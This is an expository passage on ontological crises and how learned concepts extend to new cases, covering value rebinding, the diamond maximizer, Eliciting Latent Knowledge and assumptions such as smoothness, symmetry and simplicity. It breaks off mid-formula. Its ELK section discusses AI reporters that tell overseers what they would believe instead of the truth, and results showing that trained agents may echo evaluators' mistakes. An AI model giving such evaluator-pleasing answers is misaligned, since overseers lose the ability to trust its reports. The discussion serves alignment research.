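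Relying on structure alone can be more harmful when two states differ in value but not in behaviour. Suppose the old model has one state for a diamond in a display case and another for a perfect fake, and both look the same and respond in the same way to every action. Swapping them changes none of the model's predictions, so for every map that gives the diamond's value to the real diamond, an equally good map gives it to the fake.

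De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and in need of too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, one reader thought the search for an algorithm was premature because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change if we swap the two distributions. The full objective does treat the two ontologies alike, because swapping them only rearranges its terms. But it doesn't guarantee that translating a goal through an intermediate model gives the same result as translating it directly. An agent's final goal could therefore depend on the order of its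 discoveries, as the use of "bird" did for Wilson's islanders.

The paper ends by suggesting that programmers could specify a single model and give utilities for only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise to the others. In the corridor example, the model would include corridors of both lengths but assign utilities only to states in the shorter one. The utility function would then be a partial function on a fixed set, and the crisis would become a problem about off-support inputs. This makes the problem easier to state but doesn't solve it, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" agree on every state that has a utility. The proposal also requires a model broad enough to include whatever the agent later discovers.

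### An agent that never gives up its ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent adopts the new model, but some agents would not. An agent's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. If its designers specify both the prior and the utility function in one ontology, the agent has no hypotheses outside that ontology to adopt. Surprising evidence can only confuse it or lead it to a more complicated hypothesis in the same ontology. Its utility function remains well defined, so it never faces a crisis in de Blanc's sense, but the function may no longer correspond to anything its designers wanted.

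Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) illustrates this with the task of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The goal seems easy to define, since we can measure the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. LessWrong's *ontology identification* considers designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics. Their agent's hypotheses are all the possible universes made of indivisible atoms, and the agent can work out what its webcam would show in each.

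The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest universe of indivisible atoms that fits these results contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. Its behaviour in our world is hard to predict, but it would have no direct reason to make diamonds here.

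Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not help if the utility function still counted only indivisible carbon atoms. Suppose the function gives the same value c to every quantum universe, and that the agent's actions don't affect the probability P(Q) that it lives in one. The expected utility of an action a is then

c · P(Q) + Σ P(w) · U(w, a)

where the sum runs over the atomic universes w. The term c · P(Q) is the same for every action, so only the atomic universes affect the agent's choice. An agent that was 99.9999% sure of quantum physics would act just as if it had given quantum physics a probability of zero.

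Most people would expect a sensible agent that discovers nuclei to count any atom with six protons as carbon. The LessWrong page calls the general task "utility rebinding" and identifies no candidate formula for it. One idea is to write a program that searches each new model for a characteristic structure. Carbon could be anything made of six things of each of three kinds and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. In our universe the three kinds would be electrons, protons and neutrons. But about 1% of natural carbon atoms have a seventh neutron. A strict search would reject those atoms and their neighbours, which would not be bonded to four similar atoms, and so leave out about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond.

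Whether such atoms should count is partly a question about values. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but the original goal did not mention neutrons. The LessWrong page compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of them and lack others. Any new definition of "person" then implicitly decides how much chimpanzees matter. The agent could ask its programmers such questions, but if its definition of "programmer" also refers to indivisible carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers.

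### Ontological crises in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) argues that people face the same problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goal refers to everyday objects such as coins, so its program stops with an error when a prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics. Dai thinks people's everyday models are similar to the robot's. They divide the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and treat pain almost as a label attached to a person. A person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself to do the same.

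People still care about pain after learning about particles. According to Dai, this is because they keep their everyday model and their values and consult physics only in limited circumstances, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this would still work in a future where some people had many copies of themselves or had merged into group minds. People could then no longer rely on the everyday model to pick out one self or one other person.

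A standard example of an ontological crisis, used in LessWrong's definition, is a believer losing faith in God. Dai considers this a mild crisis at most, because the believer's model still contains the self, other people and inert matter, and only the number of gods has changed.

Dai also takes seriously the possibility that there is no acceptable translation. People dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want the translation to follow some principle, but evolution put our models together piecemeal and there may be no principled way to translate them. A commenter on the essay thinks the problem is more likely to have too many solutions than too few. If we ask only that the robot still collects change in ordinary houses, countless new goals would qualify. The two views are compatible, because there could be many translations and no principle for choosing among them.

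Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should feel about its components as we felt about the whole. Suppose people valued warmth in the outside world for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The essay recommends that they conclude that warm water is as warm as ever and that they now know what its warmth consists of, rather than that nothing is really warm and there is nothing left to value.

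The essay admits that consistency can't justify this choice, because an agent that had lost all concern for warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued the motion of particles. It instead addresses its argument to people who are still undecided and would probably find it senseless to end up valuing nothing.

Applying the principle takes judgement even in the essay's own examples. If people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had valued that fluid, the closest thing in modern physics might be electricity. According to the essay, it would be better to start again from their original feelings about warmth. People might also have valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing. On discovering that the two have different causes, they could keep valuing both or change their minds about one. This case resembles "jade", a word that turned out to cover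 two minerals. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that most discussions of the subject use examples in which the right resolution seems fairly obvious. The simple version of the heat example is one of these, so its success is little evidence about harder cases.

### The two reporters

An AI system may also learn a model of the world whose ontology differs from that of its users, who still want to ask it questions in their own terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. An AI system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible series of actions, and a search program picks a series whose predicted video looks good to people.

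Some action sequences would produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the system must somehow represent what happened. The owners therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the system's internal calculations. They can supply correct answers only for cases simple enough for people to check.

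Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the system's model into human terms. For example, if the system records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

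| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

If the training questions include only cases like the first two rows, both reporters have the same training loss. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

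Obvious ways to favour the direct translator have weaknesses. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translation could become more complicated as the system's own model grows. If the system reasons about quantum fields, the translator has to connect fields to atoms, atoms to solid objects, and solid objects to a diamond in a vault. Another approach is to penalise slow reporters, since the translator can reuse calculations the system has already made. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising, but it too could fail if the reasoning needed to imitate people on the training questions is easy enough. Later proposals tried to select reporters that could also learn other tasks easily. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that a human simulator could be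 deliberately scrambled so that nobody could adapt it, and might still be simpler and faster than the translator.

The owners could also try to learn the system's model themselves to check harder cases. In the worst case, however, the model that predicts best contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents would guarantee a translation, but only where the conditions for natural latents hold.

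### Results from 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the agent itself considers it the most probable. In one of their examples, an agent learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two policies give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

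The paper proves two results about such cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is good enough at earning the reward gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an agent that does this. The second result is close to the null-set argument and has the same limit, because real training methods have inductive biases and so are not indifferent. It shows that correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how often a particular method would fail.

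In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence what a model learns by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. The training prompts stated the evaluator's suggestibility, and s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When tested with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions.

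This is modest evidence that a model can extend the idea of a better evaluator beyond its training labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. Whenever s was below 1, training also rewarded the model more for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so the new label continued a pattern already in the rewards. The task also used one-digit sums, which people can easily check, whereas the two reporters disagree about cases that people can't check.

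Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a different use for a model of what people believe. If a robot hand is in front of a ball and an evaluator approves because it seems to be holding the ball, the designers should treat the approval as evidence that holding the ball is good. In their theory, a person's ontology is a list of features, and the value of a course of events is

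G = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ

where λᵢ is the strength of feature i and rᵢ is how much the person values it. The person's feedback follows the same formula, but with the strengths that the person believes to be present.

The vault example shows when this is enough. Let r₁ be the value of having the diamond in the vault and r₂ the value of having a diamond on the screen. If people always believe that both are present or that neither is, their feedback reveals only the sum r₁ + r₂. If that sum is 10, the diamond could be worth 10 and the image 0, making a perfect fake worth 0, or the reverse, making it worth 10. Feedback on one fake that people know is fake would reveal r₂, and therefore r₁. In general, the combinations of features people believe they are seeing must be varied enough that adding and scaling them can produce every combination that can actually occur.

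If the condition holds, the designers can evaluate even fakes that no one would detect, provided that they can measure which features are actually present, they know what people believe, and people's values follow the linear formula in new cases as well as old ones. Lang and Forré suggest that designers without an exact list of human features could use a large AI model's internal features instead, if a linear map converts them into the human ones in a way that fits people's beliefs. This remains a proposal, since the paper is theoretical.

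Friedl and colleagues avoid the deeper difficulty by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matched nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues avoid it too, by considering only clear questions about concrete facts, so a reporter that calls a fake a diamond is wrong. If the vault held a crystal of carbon-14, a perfect direct translator could report its exact composition, but the vault's owners would still have to decide whether that was the diamond they wanted to protect.

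## Assumptions that would fix an extension

The vault's owners need more than the cases they have already labelled to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. A further condition on the concept could settle new cases without contradicting the null-set argument. Mathematicians, machine learning researchers and philosophers have proposed such conditions, which differ in how many extensions they exclude and in the reasons for accepting them.

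### Smoothness

The simplest smoothness assumption limits how fast a score can change. A function f is Lipschitz with constant σ if

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ σ · d(a, b)

for all inputs a and b, where d is the distance between them. Suppose we know f on a set A and want its value at a new input x. Each known value f(a) confines f(x) to the range from f(a) − σ · d(x, a) to f(a) + σ · d(x, a). All these limits apply at once, so f(x) lies between

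lower(x) = the maximum of f(a) − σ · d(x, a)

upper(x) = the minimum of f(a) + σ · d(x, a)

taken over every a in A (or the limiting values, if no maximum or minimum exists). Petrakis (2018), in *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis*, gives the short derivation and the classical theorem that goes with it. If we use either formula for every x, the result is itself an extension with Lipschitz constant σ, and every other such extension lies between the two.

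Suppose f(x) = x from 0 to 1, and the slope of f is always between −2 and 2. The nearest known point to 1.5 is 1, where f is 1, so f(1.5) lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, f(3) lies between −3 and 5. The range of possible values is four times as wide as the distance from the edge of the data, so the assumption constrains f less at points further from the data.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose taking the limit on slopes from the support instead of assuming a limit of 2, which the data don't establish. They assume that slopes outside the support are no more extreme than those inside it. If f(x) = x between 0 and 1, every slope there is 1, so under this assumption f(3) must be 3. The lower and upper bounds on f are equal on the support, and a user doesn't need to know where the support ends.

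Their assumption can also be applied to the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes, or to a higher derivative. Suppose we know x² only from −3 to 3, where its slopes run from −6 to 6. Assuming that the slopes stay in that range puts the value at 10 between −33 and 51, but the true value is 100. The second derivative is 2 throughout the known range, so assuming that it stays at 2 gives exactly 100. We can't tell from the data between −3 and 3 which version of the assumption to use.

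Researchers often use smoothness to bound a model's error on a new distribution by its error on the old one plus a term for the distance between the two. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds are useful only for small shifts. If each of d inputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training and now ranges from 0 to 1 + δ, the distance grows in proportion to δ√d. For a picture with 3,072 colour values and δ = 0.1, the distance is several units, which makes the bound too large to constrain a score between 0 and 1.

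A more specific assumption about the tail of a distribution can replace a general limit on slopes. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) approximates the far tail with the generalised Pareto family, which limit theorems justify for a wide range of distributions. The method suits larger values of a familiar quantity, such as a flood higher than any on record, but does not apply to new arrangements of familiar parts.

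### Analyticity

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a sum of powers such as 1 + 2x + 3x² + … Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic. If two analytic functions of one variable agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole connected range where both are defined. Knowing sin x exactly between −π and π would therefore determine its value at 3π. *ANGLE* (2026), a method for predicting angles, relies on this theorem to extend its predictions beyond the training range.

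Analyticity fixes the extension only if we know the function exactly on the known region. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know an analytic function only to within some error, however small, its value at a point outside that region could be anything. We can bound the error there only if we also assume that the function stays below some fixed size, and even then accuracy can fall very quickly with distance. In one of Trefethen's examples, the function is bounded on a long strip of the complex plane and we know it at one end. Each time we move 1.47 half-widths along the strip, the number of reliable digits falls by a factor of ten. To have three correct digits at a distance of 2π half-widths, we would need to start with 45,000 correct digits.

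Extrapolation works better on other shapes. If we know an analytic function to some number of digits on a disk of radius 1, and it is bounded on a disk of radius R, we still know half of those digits at radius √R. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) likewise finds that extrapolation from noisy samples works over a fraction of the distance on which the function is smooth. Beyond a certain number of samples, adding more doesn't reduce the error.

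Adcock and colleagues have a more encouraging result for functions of many variables that are analytic in the complex sense and depend less and less on the later variables. For these functions, the error outside the training range can shrink towards zero as the sample grows, even if every test input lies outside the support. Suppose each variable ran from −1 to 1 in training and now runs from −ω to ω. One of the conditions is then

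((ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σ bᵢ < ε

where bᵢ reflects how sensitive the function is to variable i, ε is a fixed allowance, and p sets how fast the error falls. With p = 1/2 the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of samples. To extend every range by 10%, the total sensitivity Σ bᵢ has to be below about 0.36ε. To double every range, it has to be below about 0.02ε. Adcock and colleagues also trained networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow, and in both cases the error on distant inputs kept falling as they added samples.

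These assumptions are well justified in physics and engineering, because mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many families of differential equations are analytic in this sense. They suit concepts less well, because an analytic score that was exactly 1 throughout some region of the input space would be 1 everywhere. A concept that gave every reddish frame a full score would therefore give blue frames a full score too. An analytic score can distinguish between inputs only if it is graded, approaching 1 without reaching it.

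### Symmetry

A symmetry assumption connects a new case to old ones through some transformation. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, apply the idea to functions that turn one list into another. To filter a list is to keep only the items that meet some condition. A function f is filter-equivariant if, for every condition, filtering before or after f makes no difference:

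f(filter(list)) = filter(f(list))

Suppose we have seen a function called "reverse" only on pairs, where it turned [2, 3] into [3, 2]. Kripke's sceptic could say that it reverses pairs and leaves longer lists unchanged, so reverse [2, 4, 3] is [2, 4, 3]. If the function is filter-equivariant, we can work out the right answer by removing one number at a time.

| Number removed | What remains of the input | Its reversal | Order in the full output |
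|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | [2, 3] | [3, 2] | 3 comes before 2 |
| 3 | [2, 4] | [4, 2] | 4 comes before 2 |
| 2 | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | 3 comes before 4 |

The pairs also show that each number appears exactly once, so the only possible output is [3, 4, 2]. The sceptic's proposal fails because removing 4 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 3], not [3, 2].

This derivation used three pairs. If we had seen only [2, 3] become [3, 2], the function might have been sorting numbers from highest to lowest. Sorting is also filter-equivariant, and it would give [4, 3, 2]. To exclude it, Lewis and colleagues add a second symmetry, map equivariance, which requires f to give the same result whether the items are replaced with others before or after f is applied, so f can't depend on how large the numbers are. The only functions that return every item once and have both symmetries are reversing the list and leaving it unchanged,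 so seeing what f does to one pair of different items is enough to determine its output for lists of any length.

Some regular rules lack the symmetry. One repeats the first item once, the second twice and the third three times, so that [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. This rule is easy to learn, but it lacks the symmetry because it depends on each item's position, which filtering changes. Lewis and colleagues also concede that a sceptic can doubt the symmetry as readily as the rule. A function could respect the symmetry on all lists of up to 20 items and violate it on longer ones, and no collection of short examples would reveal the violation.

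In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) distinguish two kinds of things a learner can detect, coordinates and coincidences. A coordinate, such as a position or a date, keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values at any length. They prove that if a learner has a limited set of internal states, detects only coincidences, and is right on all inputs up to a certain length, it is right on every input its memory can hold. For example, a suitable procedure for reversing a list meets only eight different situations, all of which occur in lists of two symbols. Their machine trained on strings of at most five symbols and, after they enlarged its memory, reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake.

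A learner of this kind can't acquire "grue", which depends on the date. It could acquire quus only if it had enough spare states to count up to 57 and then change its answers. He and Wu have therefore explained how a child might learn to add rather than quadd. Their theorem is about learners, though, and a sceptic can still ask why the concept such a learner acquires should be the right one.

### Causal invariance

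If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a classifier can do well by using the background, but it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. One remedy is to require that a concept depend only on relations that stay the same across environments, such as sets of photographs from different countries. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) defends a general form of this idea, drawing on Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same under all admissible transformations.

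A small example shows how invariance can identify a cause. In each environment, X₁ is random with standard deviation e. The target Y is X₁ plus noise with the same standard deviation, and X₂ is Y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The table gives the best weights for predicting Y in two environments.

| Inputs used | Best weights when e = 1 | Best weights when e = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
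| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

Using both inputs gives the lowest error within each environment, but only the weight on X₁ alone is the same in both. X₁ is also the input that causes Y. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method from 2019, turns this into an objective. It looks for a description φ of the input and a rule w such that

w has the lowest loss L_e(w ∘ φ) in every training environment e

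and, among the pairs that satisfy this, chooses the one with the lowest total loss. In the example, φ would keep X₁ and discard X₂.

The method often fails to do what it was designed to do. Solving the objective exactly is hard, so researchers use a simplified version in which w is linear. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, tested this version on a label with two signals, each either 1 or −1. The first signal has the same error rate in every environment, while the second's error rate varies and rises to 90% in the test. The last three columns show the loss in that test.

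| First signal wrong | Second signal wrong in training | Ordinary training | Exact method | Simplified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% or 20% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 20% or 25% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In the first case the simplified method finds the invariant rule, and in the second it does worse than ordinary training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that even the exact method succeeds in a linear setting only if the training environments outnumber the dimensions along which environments can differ. In a non-linear setting, they construct a rule that nearly satisfies the objective and matches the ideal rule on almost all training inputs, but has almost zero accuracy when the misleading correlations are reversed.

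The method has a more basic limitation outside the support because, as Kamath and colleagues explain, it compares two environments only on descriptions φ(x) that both produce. All its losses are averages over the training environments, so the null-set argument applies to any input that has probability zero in all of them. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about causal models in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. A causal relation stays the same when someone intervenes on its inputs, but if the intervention pushes the inputs beyond the training support, predicting the result requires strong assumptions about the form of the relation. Their method assumes that the relation continues in a straight line. Invariance can therefore establish that a concept depends on shape and not on background without determining how the concept applies to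 shapes outside the training support.

The result also depends on the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right factors. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who holds that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments. Nozick thought that scientists discover the admissible transformations and the objective facts together.

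The history of "mass" fits Nozick's description. Invariance favours rest mass as the extension of Newton's word because rest mass is the same for every observer. But Newton didn't know the transformations that relate fast-moving observers. Physicists could use the principle to choose an extension only after they had a theory of the new cases.

### Simplicity

When two rules fit the data equally well, most people prefer the simpler one. A standard measure of a pattern's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Solomonoff prediction, a theory from the 1960s, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) and bases its predictions on the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

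Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers someone who has seen a row of ten zeros. In Python, two short lines print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros followed by ones also needs a counter. Solomonoff prediction gives more weight to shorter programs, so it seems to favour another zero. But in a language that had "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command, the second program would be shorter. Goodman had made the same point about "green" and "grue". Lewis's natural properties would give us a reason to prefer one language over another, if we could tell which properties are natural.

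How a curve is extended depends on the language used to describe it in the same way. Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x − 1), which are equal at 1 and 2 and stay close in between. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. x² is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and 4^(x − 1) is one when only the vertical axis is. The researchers fitted straight lines to noisy data between 1 and 2 and used them to predict values up to 10.

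| True curve | Error with both axes logarithmic | Error with only the vertical axis logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 3.2% | Over 9,999% |
| 4^(x − 1) | 99.8% | 12.8% |

"Choose the straightest line" leads to either curve, depending on how we draw the axes.

Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of language matters less than it seems. A program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the two measures of length never differ by more than the length of a translator. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that even if a language has a one-word name for a complicated object, compiling the program into more basic instructions brings back the full description. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), enough data will override any difference due to the choice of language.

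That reply works for cases on which data will arrive. Two rules that agree throughout the support give the same probability to everything we observe, so observation never changes the ratio of their weights. Suppose one language makes "go by the front half" 20 bits shorter than "go by the rear half", and another makes it 20 bits longer. Users of the two languages favour opposite rules by about a million to one, and a billion photographs of single-coloured bicycles will not change those odds. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because both users become nearly certain that no half-and-half bicycle will appear.

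Neth also points out that no computer can calculate the exact Solomonoff weights, and that computable approximations don't always converge. Anyone who wants a usable method has to give up the guarantee that different languages will eventually agree.

It is also unclear why the simplest extension should be the right one. The success of simple theories in science is some evidence that simplicity is a guide to how the world works, although *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds that this argument is weaker in systems where many simple patterns rarely occur. There is less reason to think that simplicity is a guide to what people mean. For example, "jade" covers two minerals, although a word for only one of them would have a shorter definition.

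### Idealised human judgement

Under another approach, a new case counts as "harm" if the people who use the concept would say so after reflection, with enough time and information. Roderick Firth proposed a definition of this type for moral terms in 1952, based on how a fully informed and impartial observer would react. The approach is appealing because the users of a word seem to have more authority over it than a limit on slopes or the length of a program does. It also allows for error, since a tired community that gave the wrong answer to 68 + 57 would correct itself after checking.

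How many extensions this excludes depends on who the judges are, what they know and how they deliberate. Wilson's two groups of islanders classed aeroplanes by how they first met one. A better procedure would tell both groups about both histories, so their answers would no longer depend on that accident. But they might then have no reason to prefer either answer, and some might choose differently from others.

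The standard is hardest to apply to cases that the judges haven't experienced either. Wei Dai imagines a future in which people have many copies of themselves, and we might want judges to tell us whether a copy counts as the same person. Judges who have never been copied may lack relevant knowledge. But if we let them be copied first, we have to decide which of the resulting copies still count as our judges, which is the question we wanted them to answer.

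New ways of influencing people cause a similar problem. Imagine a technique that leaves everyone who undergoes it glad they did. They deny that it is harmful, but many people who haven't undergone it are horrified. To disqualify the first group because the technique corrupted their judgement, we would have to distinguish corruption from learning, which also changes people's minds. For that we would need a concept very close to "harm".

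Even small interventions raise the problem. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers by altering photographs, so a definition based on reflection has to specify whether the judges may also see the original photograph.

The more we idealise the judges, the less evidence we have about them. Nobody has ever had all the relevant information or thought about one question for ten thousand years. When we say what such a person would conclude, we are predicting how a human mind would work far outside the conditions that shaped it, much like the dispositionalist who makes claims about people with enormous brains. We could instead use what well-informed people would say after a week of discussion, which we can find out, but they may still disagree.

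A machine would also have to predict idealised judgements from people's actual judgements. Its training data would again cover only familiar cases, so its predictions about new ones would depend on its inductive bias. Idealised judgement is therefore better as an account of what would make an extension right than as a method for finding the right one.

### All the assumptions applied to one bicycle

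Suppose we describe each frame by two numbers, the redness of its front half and the redness of its rear half. The training data contain only all-red frames, at (1, 1) with a score of 1, and all-blue frames, at (0, 0) with a score of 0. The half-and-half bicycle is at (1, 0).

| Assumption | Possible scores for the half-and-half bicycle | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of at most 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.71 | The measure of distance |
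| Slope of at most 1 | 0 to 1 | The measure of distance |
| Analyticity | Any | Whether the data vary in every direction |
| Symmetry between the halves and between the colours | 0.5 | Whether halves and colours are interchangeable |
| Causal invariance | Any, if no environment has mixed frames | The choice of environments |
| Simplicity | 1 for "go by the front", 0 for "go by the rear" | The language of description |
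| Idealised judgement | Whatever people would say, if they agree | The judges and the procedure |

The lowest slope that fits the data is about 0.71, because the two known points are √2 apart and their scores differ by 1. The rule "go by the front half" has a slope of 1, and any slope limit that allows this rule also allows every score from 0 to 1.

Analyticity doesn't fix the extension here, even if the data are exact and include a single-coloured frame in every shade from blue to red. The redness of the front half and the redness of the rear half are both analytic scores, and they agree on every single-coloured frame. Those frames all lie on one line, and the values of an analytic function of two variables along a line don't determine its values elsewhere. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* deals with a similar problem, in which only one input at a time varied during training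 and the model has to predict the effect of every combination. The functions x + y and x + y + xy agree whenever either input is zero, so such data can't distinguish them. The paper gets a definite answer by assuming a model in which the output comes from functions of weighted sums of the inputs.

A simpler assumption of this kind is that the score is the sum of separate contributions from the two halves of the frame. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which such additive structure let a model handle new combinations of familiar parts. In our example, the score of a frame with a red front and the score of its mirror image, with a red rear, must add up to 1, the sum of the scores for all-red and all-blue frames. This doesn't determine either score, but a label for one of the two bicycles would also determine the score of the other.

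To derive the symmetry result, let s be the score of the half-and-half bicycle. If the halves are interchangeable, the mirror image also has the score s. If the colours are interchangeable, swapping red and blue changes the score to 1 − s. But swapping the colours of the half-and-half bicycle produces its mirror image, so s = 1 − s and s must be 0.5. A classifier that has to answer "red" or "blue" therefore cannot respect both symmetries.

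The photographs give us no reason to accept the symmetry between the halves, because swapping the halves of a single-coloured frame changes nothing. Someone who mostly sees bicycles coming towards them might reasonably judge by the front half of the frame.

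## Keeping several extensions open, or declining to extend

A system could keep both rules for the half-and-half bicycle and ask someone to choose between them, or it could refuse to classify the bicycle. Neither response needs a principle that selects one extension in advance, but both have drawbacks, which we can measure by counting the questions asked or the inputs refused.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

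Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, starts from the idea that most concepts are labels for collections of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. We now generally define death as brain death, and we would have to revise that too if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

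In a post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong defines four terms:

- Model splintering is when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another.
- Value splintering is when a goal, preference or reward function becomes invalid because of model splintering.
- Concept extrapolation is carrying a feature or concept from one model of the world to another.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, preference, reward function or goal.

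When a stopped heart no longer always coincided with the other signs of death, the model splintered. If an AI had the goal of preventing deaths, that goal would splinter too. Replacing the old definition with brain death is concept extrapolation, and for that AI it is also value extrapolation.

Armstrong told Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that the cases these terms cover lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to an ontological crisis. The concept of a car has one obvious extension to the new colour, but some concepts have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, has one extension in physics, where temperature relates energy to entropy, and another in the study of how people feel heat and cold.

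Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, also gives a formal version. A model consists of a set of features, a set of possible environments and a probability distribution Q over those environments. A relation r links the environments of an old model to those of a new one, and the two distributions must satisfy

Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁))

for every set E₀ of old environments and every set E₁ of new ones. Here r(E₀) contains every new environment linked to something in E₀, and r⁻¹ works in the other direction. Suppose the old model contains only "red" and "blue" bicycles, while the new one describes each half separately and gives the half-and-half frame a probability of 0.3. If r links that frame to nothing, the second condition fails, because 0.3 is greater than 0. If r links it to "red", to "blue" or to both, suitable probabilities for the other frames will satisfy both conditions.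 The formalism therefore records a choice of extension but doesn't make one. Armstrong told Filan that it might be useful only as a tool for thinking.

### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a practical way to keep several extensions open. They train a network with a shared base and several output layers, called heads, each of which classifies every input. Besides the labelled training data, the network receives unlabelled examples of the new inputs. Training minimises

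Σ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

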